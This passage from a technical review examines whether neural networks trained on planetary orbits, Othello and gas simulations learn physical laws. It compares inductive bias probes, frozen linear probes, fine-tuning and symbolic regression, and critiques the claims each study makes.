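2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

Suppose move orders A and B lead to the same board and C leads to a different one. Across the 100 copies, the predictions for A and B should always agree, while those for A and C should agree only about half the time. One score measures agreement within a state, and the other measures separation between states. Both are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one. Despite its name, the method differs from the probes in the rest of this report because it changes the network's weights.

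For orbits, where states are continuous, the labels were linear functions of the planets' masses, velocities and positions. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

On Othello, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but the model did badly on the inductive bias probe. It scored 0.703 for agreement within a board, about the same as a transformer that started from random weights (0.708). For separating different boards, it scored 0.624, below the other transformer's 0.843. Pretraining lowered the separation score in all five architectures tested.

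The transformer's errors were related to legal moves. Its separation score was lower for different boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than for boards whose legal moves differed (0.625). The network had been trained to predict moves, and fine-tuning seemed to group boards by the moves they allow.

Vafa and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on ordinary probes. Many variables may be decodable from the same layer, and a probe cannot show which the network uses. The result also depends on how the researcher describes the state, as with "black" and "mine" in the Othello model. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two inputs share a state. And the contents of a frozen layer may not predict how the network will behave on a new task, which is what matters to someone who plans to fine-tune it.

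A low score on their test is also ambiguous, because it shows that fine-tuning on a few arbitrary labels does not favour the board, but the network may still represent it. A network could store both the exact board and the order of the moves. With only 100 labelled examples, fine-tuning can fit the labels using either one, and it will extrapolate badly if it uses the order. In another of their experiments, pretraining did help the transformer with questions about the board. After fine-tuning, it was 95.6% accurate at telling which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

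### Reading force from the frozen network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network. They used familiar systems to fit a linear probe that predicts force from the activations at one of the later layers, then tested it on 50 sets of systems with parameters outside the training range. They call this method PhyIP, short for Non-Invasive Physical Probe. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value and the correlation between predicted and true forces.

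| Method | Weights changed in the network | Error (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw coordinates | None | 65.2 | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on activations | None | 24.5 | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear probe on activations | None | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | None | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | Last layer | 45.3 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning, whole network | All | 81.5 | 0.05 |

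Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had encoded the physics all along and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They compare this to the observer effect, in which a measurement disturbs the thing measured.

They also count nonlinear probes among the "invasive" methods, but their results don't support this. The nonlinear probe had slightly lower error and slightly lower correlation than the linear one. It cannot damage the representation, because the activations it receives are fixed. A nonlinear probe may compute the answer itself, as Hewitt and Liang showed with random labels, but that is a separate problem. It can also show whether a linear probe was too weak, as it did for Yao and colleagues. The results here are evidence against using fine-tuning as a measurement.

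Fine-tuning had changed the weights in the deeper layers by about 10%, and the activations there no longer resembled the originals. Among the units whose weights had changed most, the highest correlation of any single unit with speed or distance had fallen by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass was unchanged. The paper calls this erasure, but the drop is small, and a probe that combines many units might still have recovered both quantities.

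They blame the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, saying every star had the same mass. That fits the test on the Solar System, whose planets share one star, but not the experiment that produced the five strange formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues drew the stars' masses at random from between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's.

The linear probe also failed in places on the real Solar System. Its correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus, the correlation was about 0.8 but the error was about 70%, so the probe tracked changes in the force but got its size wrong. The fine-tuned network did far worse on some planets. For Jupiter, its correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun pushed the planet away.

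Internò and colleagues don't report a baseline from an untrained network. The linear probe on raw coordinates did badly, but force is a nonlinear function of the coordinates, and random layers can make such functions linearly decodable. The results therefore don't show how much of the correlation of 0.91 comes from training. Kutluozen and colleagues, including two of the PhyIP authors, later argued that high linear decodability is too permissive a test.

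The two studies are compatible. One measured what a network does after fine-tuning on a few labels, and the other measured what a linear probe can extract before fine-tuning. A probe can read force from the frozen network even if fine-tuning doesn't use it.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the network in the 2025 study had failed and how to fix it. They first examined its coordinate bins. Each bin starts training with a random vector, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. A linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit formed a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of space cannot work out distances, let alone gravity. This explanation goes too far, because a network that predicts positions with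 an R² above 0.9999 must have precise information about position in some form.

They then trained their own transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. The orbits ranged from circles to long ellipses. The main experiment varied the context length, the number of past positions the network receives. The table gives approximate R² values for linear probes at the best layer.

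| Positions in the context | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network given two positions Newtonian and the one given 100 Keplerian. Intermediate input lengths gave a gradual transition between the two. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, which they attribute to its greater robustness to noise. A researcher who chose between the two networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that encodes force less well.

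The probes do not show that one network has information the other lacks. In these simulations GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, is 1, so position and velocity determine the whole ellipse. For example, half its longer diameter, a, satisfies

1/a = 2/r − v²

where v is the planet's speed. The position by itself determines the acceleration, which is what "force" means here because the planet's mass plays no role. Any layer that encodes position and velocity contains both descriptions, and the scores measure how easily a linear probe can read each one.

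Part of the high score for force is also to be expected from accurate prediction. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A linear probe can therefore compute acceleration from three stored positions, just as it can compute velocity from two. With only two positions in context, a network can hardly predict the next one without producing something equivalent to the acceleration. But this approximation can't explain the whole result. It breaks down when a planet on a long ellipse passes close to its star. It also gives only the horizontal and vertical components of the force, not its size, which is a nonlinear function of them, and Liu and colleagues could decode the size almost exactly too.

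The two 2026 papers also describe similar scores differently. Liu and colleagues say that an R² of about 0.9 "partially captures" force, while Internò and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.91 as recovery of the law. Even with the best possible scale and offset, predictions with a correlation of 0.91 explain only 0.91², or about 0.83, of the variance. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different networks and only the probe in the earlier table was tested on systems outside its training range. But both groups found that a transformer with a long context encodes force imperfectly, and they disagree mainly about how to describe this result.

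### A bound on the probe's error

Internò and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect physical quantities to be linearly decodable from an accurate network. Let x be the state of the system, such as the pressure at every point of a gas. Let Δx be its change over one time step, s = Φ(x) the quantity of interest and Δs the change in s. They assume that the network predicts the next state as

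x + g(h)

where h is the activation and g is the rest of the network, which turns h into a correction. They also assume that g(0) = 0 and that Φ is smooth. Two approximations then lead to a linear probe:

Δs ≈ ∇Φ(x) · Δx

Δx ≈ Jh

The gradient ∇Φ(x) gives the rate at which the quantity changes with each part of the state, and J is the matrix that best approximates g near zero. Combining the two lines gives Δs ≈ ∇Φ(x) · Jh. If the gradient were the same in every state, this would already be a linear probe. When it varies, the researchers replace it with its average, and they derive a limit on the resulting error:

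average squared error of the probe ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + terms of order Δt⁴

Here ε is the network's own squared prediction error, K measures how quickly the gradient changes from state to state, Var(x) is the variance of the states, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. When energy is a fixed multiple of pressure, the gradient is constant, so K is 0 and the middle term disappears. For 1/r², the gradient is −2 at r = 1 and −0.25 at r = 2, so one set of weights cannot fit both distances. This is why, they argue, the correlation was higher, at 0.96, when each time step had its own probe.

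The bound depends on conditions that may not hold. The second approximation requires g to be nearly linear, but the final formula has no term for its departure from linearity. The orbit network of the 2025 study doesn't have the assumed form, since it chooses among coordinate bins instead of adding a correction to the last position. The bound concerns the change in a quantity, while the experiments predict its next value. An upper limit also doesn't imply that a probe must fail on an inaccurate network, although the paper interprets it that way.

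Even when all the conditions hold, the bound doesn't show how the network makes its predictions. Two networks with equal prediction errors could have the same guarantee even if one fits ellipses and the other calculates forces. A successful probe would then only confirm that the network predicts well, which the researchers already knew.

### Energy in simulated gas

Internò and colleagues tested the idea on three gas simulations: a turbulent layer that cools by radiation, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. They trained four kinds of network to predict the next state from the current one, then probed for the gas's total internal energy (its heat energy). The probe applied the same weights to the activation at every grid cell and summed the results. The next table gives the average percentage error on simulations with conditions that were not in the training data.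 The linear probe's figures are for the best network in each simulation.

| Method | Turbulent layer | Red supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on raw input | 58.5 | 88.2 | 142.1 |
| Linear probe on activations | 36.9 | 18.2 | 140.4 |
| Nonlinear probe on activations | 37.2 | 19.1 | 125.5 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 32.5 | 23.4 | 65.0 |
| Fine-tuning, whole network | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.3 |

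Frozen linear and nonlinear probes again had similar errors. Fine-tuning did little harm in the first two simulations, so it does not always cause the collapse seen on orbits. In the turbulent layer, fine-tuning only the last layer gave the lowest error in the table.

The supernova results are the best argument for keeping the network frozen. All four networks predicted the explosion badly, and the linear probe's correlation with the true energy was about 0.2. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the error to 18.3%. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned score might conclude that the original network had learned the physics of the explosion, when most of the success came from training on the energy labels.

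The successes are less convincing as evidence of a learned law. In the turbulent layer, the energy is exactly 1.5 times the pressure summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. A probe on the raw input could give pressure a weight of 1.5 and everything else 0, and its only error would be the small change in energy over one time step. The raw-input baseline in the table did badly because it had a separate weight for each of more than 65,000 input values and only nine simulations to learn from. A fair baseline would use the same weights at every grid cell, as the probe on the activations did.

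The red supergiant results also weaken the claim that low prediction error makes energy decodable. A standard U-Net had a prediction error of 0.09, and the probe decoded energy from it with an error of 25.6%. A Fourier neural operator predicted the star better, with an error of 0.05, but the probe's error on it was 95.1%. These results are consistent with the bound because its constants can differ between architectures, which limits its use for comparing them. This simulation had only three test sets.

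### Formulas fitted to a probe's output

The linear probe for energy combines thousands of activation entries, so it does not look like a law. To get a formula, Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's predictions, using physical variables such as pressure and velocity as inputs. For the turbulent layer they obtained E ≈ 1.48P, where P is the pressure, and they describe this as recovering the energy law.

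But the 1.5 came from the labels, which the researchers calculated as 1.5 times the pressure. They trained the probe to reproduce these labels, so any accurate probe would give a similar formula, including one fitted to the pressure itself. The formula also can't describe the probe's predictions on the test simulations, because predictions of 1.48P would be wrong by 1.3%, while the probe was wrong by 36.9% on average.

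For the red supergiant, the search returned

E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv²

where ρ is the density and v is the gas's speed towards or away from the star's centre. The paper interprets the second term as a correction for the energy of moving gas and supports this by noting that it has the right units. However, the search heavily penalised any formula with inconsistent units, so the surviving formula was almost certain to pass that check. Internal energy also excludes the energy of bulk motion by definition. The term could instead reflect a correlation between speed and heat in this star, or an error that the probe makes in fast-moving gas.

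In the orbit experiment, the best formula for the linear probe was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that the paper treats as noise. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives a force that grows with distance, from 0.46 at r = 1 to 0.60 at r = 2. The probe on the frozen network still followed gravity more closely than the fine-tuned network, whose formula was much stranger. But the probe's labels also contained 1/r², so a formula fitted to its output cannot show how much came from the network and how much from the labels.

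### When distance looks like force

A probe can even pass for a force probe on a layer that contains no force. Suppose one entry of an activation stores the distance r and nothing else in the layer is related to gravity. In units where the force is 1/r², a linear probe trained on orbits with r between 0.9 and 1.1 can use the straight line

1 − 2(r − 1)

| r | True force, 1/r² | Probe's prediction |
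|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.235 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.826 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Inside the training range, the prediction is always within 0.04 of the truth. If distances are evenly spread over that range, the best straight line has an R² of 0.994. At r = 2, the prediction has the wrong sign, which would mean the star repels the planet. A test at a new distance would reveal this error, which a held-out test on more orbits of the same size would never detect.

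The probe causes the failure at r = 2. Even if the layer also had an entry for 1/r², a probe trained on the narrow range could still put most of its weight on r, because r and 1/r² are almost interchangeable there. Liu and colleagues used distances from 0.1 to 3.6, over which the force varies by a factor of about 1,300. A straight line in r cannot score 0.999 over such a range, so their result is much harder to explain this way.

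### Decoded, computed or used to extrapolate

The claim that a network has learned the law of gravity combines three questions:

- Is force decodable from its activations?
- Does it compute force on the way to its prediction?
- Does it extrapolate to new conditions as the law requires?

Only the first question has a fairly clear answer for the orbit networks. Force can be decoded roughly when the network has a long context, and almost exactly when it has two positions. A comparison with untrained networks would show how much of that accuracy comes from training.

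An earlier study shows how far decoding is from computing. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on sequences of number pairs with y = wx, where w was different in every sequence. The obvious method is to find w = y₁/x₁ and multiply it by the next x. But a network could also calculate x₂/x₁ and multiply that by y₁, and never compute w at all. The larger networks did encode w, usually linearly. The researchers then edited the activations to set w to 0.5. The outputs changed as expected in 4 of the 25 networks, changed partly in 5 and did not follow the edit in 16. (Some of those 16 may still have used w, since a failed edit does not rule that out.)

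Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same approach to transformers that predicted the motion of a mass on a spring. They considered three numerical methods, each with its own intermediate matrix. Probes could decode all three matrices, so decoding did not show which method the transformers used. All three matrices are functions of the same two numbers, the spring's frequency and the length of the time step, so if a network encodes one matrix, a probe can often decode the others too. They had to use further criteria, including interventions, to argue that the transformers used the matrix exponential method.

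None of the three orbit studies reports a comparable edit, though its expected effect can be calculated. The two-position network uses a time step of 0.2, so an edit that raises the encoded acceleration by 0.5 in one direction should shift the predicted next position by about 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 in the same direction. If repeated edits along well-chosen directions left the prediction unchanged, that would suggest that the network predicts the orbit without using the force a probe can read.

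A network may also fail to store a law's quantities because they barely help with its training task. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, describes sequences governed by a hidden coefficient that the data fully reveal over time. Linear probes could not find the coefficient anywhere in a network trained only to predict the next token, a task where tracking it would lower the loss by about 0.3%. When the same kind of network also had to output the coefficient, the coefficient became decodable. Mass in the orbit data could be a similar case, since a planet's own mass hardly affects its path.

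A network can store the state of a system perfectly and still predict its next state wrongly, so decoding the state does not show that the network extrapolates correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They gave the controller the exact state and added noise only to its predictions of what would happen next. As they added more noise, the controller's performance fell, but the R² for decoding the state stayed at 1.

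The researchers then tested three kinds of learned agent on simple control tasks. They had each agent predict its own future internal states and compared the predictions with the states it reached after real observations. Some agents earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the other trained parts of one such agent and planned with its predictions alone, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks.

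The fine-tuning results of Vafa and colleagues concern extrapolation to a new task after further training. Internò and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar systems measure how well a probe extrapolates, but the probe doesn't predict the orbit. To test the network itself, a researcher would keep its weights fixed and give it motion for which Newton's law and a fitted ellipse lead to different predictions.

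Suppose a sudden push halfway through the sequence puts a planet on a new ellipse. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions should follow the new orbit within two steps. One that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old and new orbits and drift away from the true path. This experiment would test Liu and colleagues' speculation that only the first, Newtonian kind of network will work in situations far from its training data.
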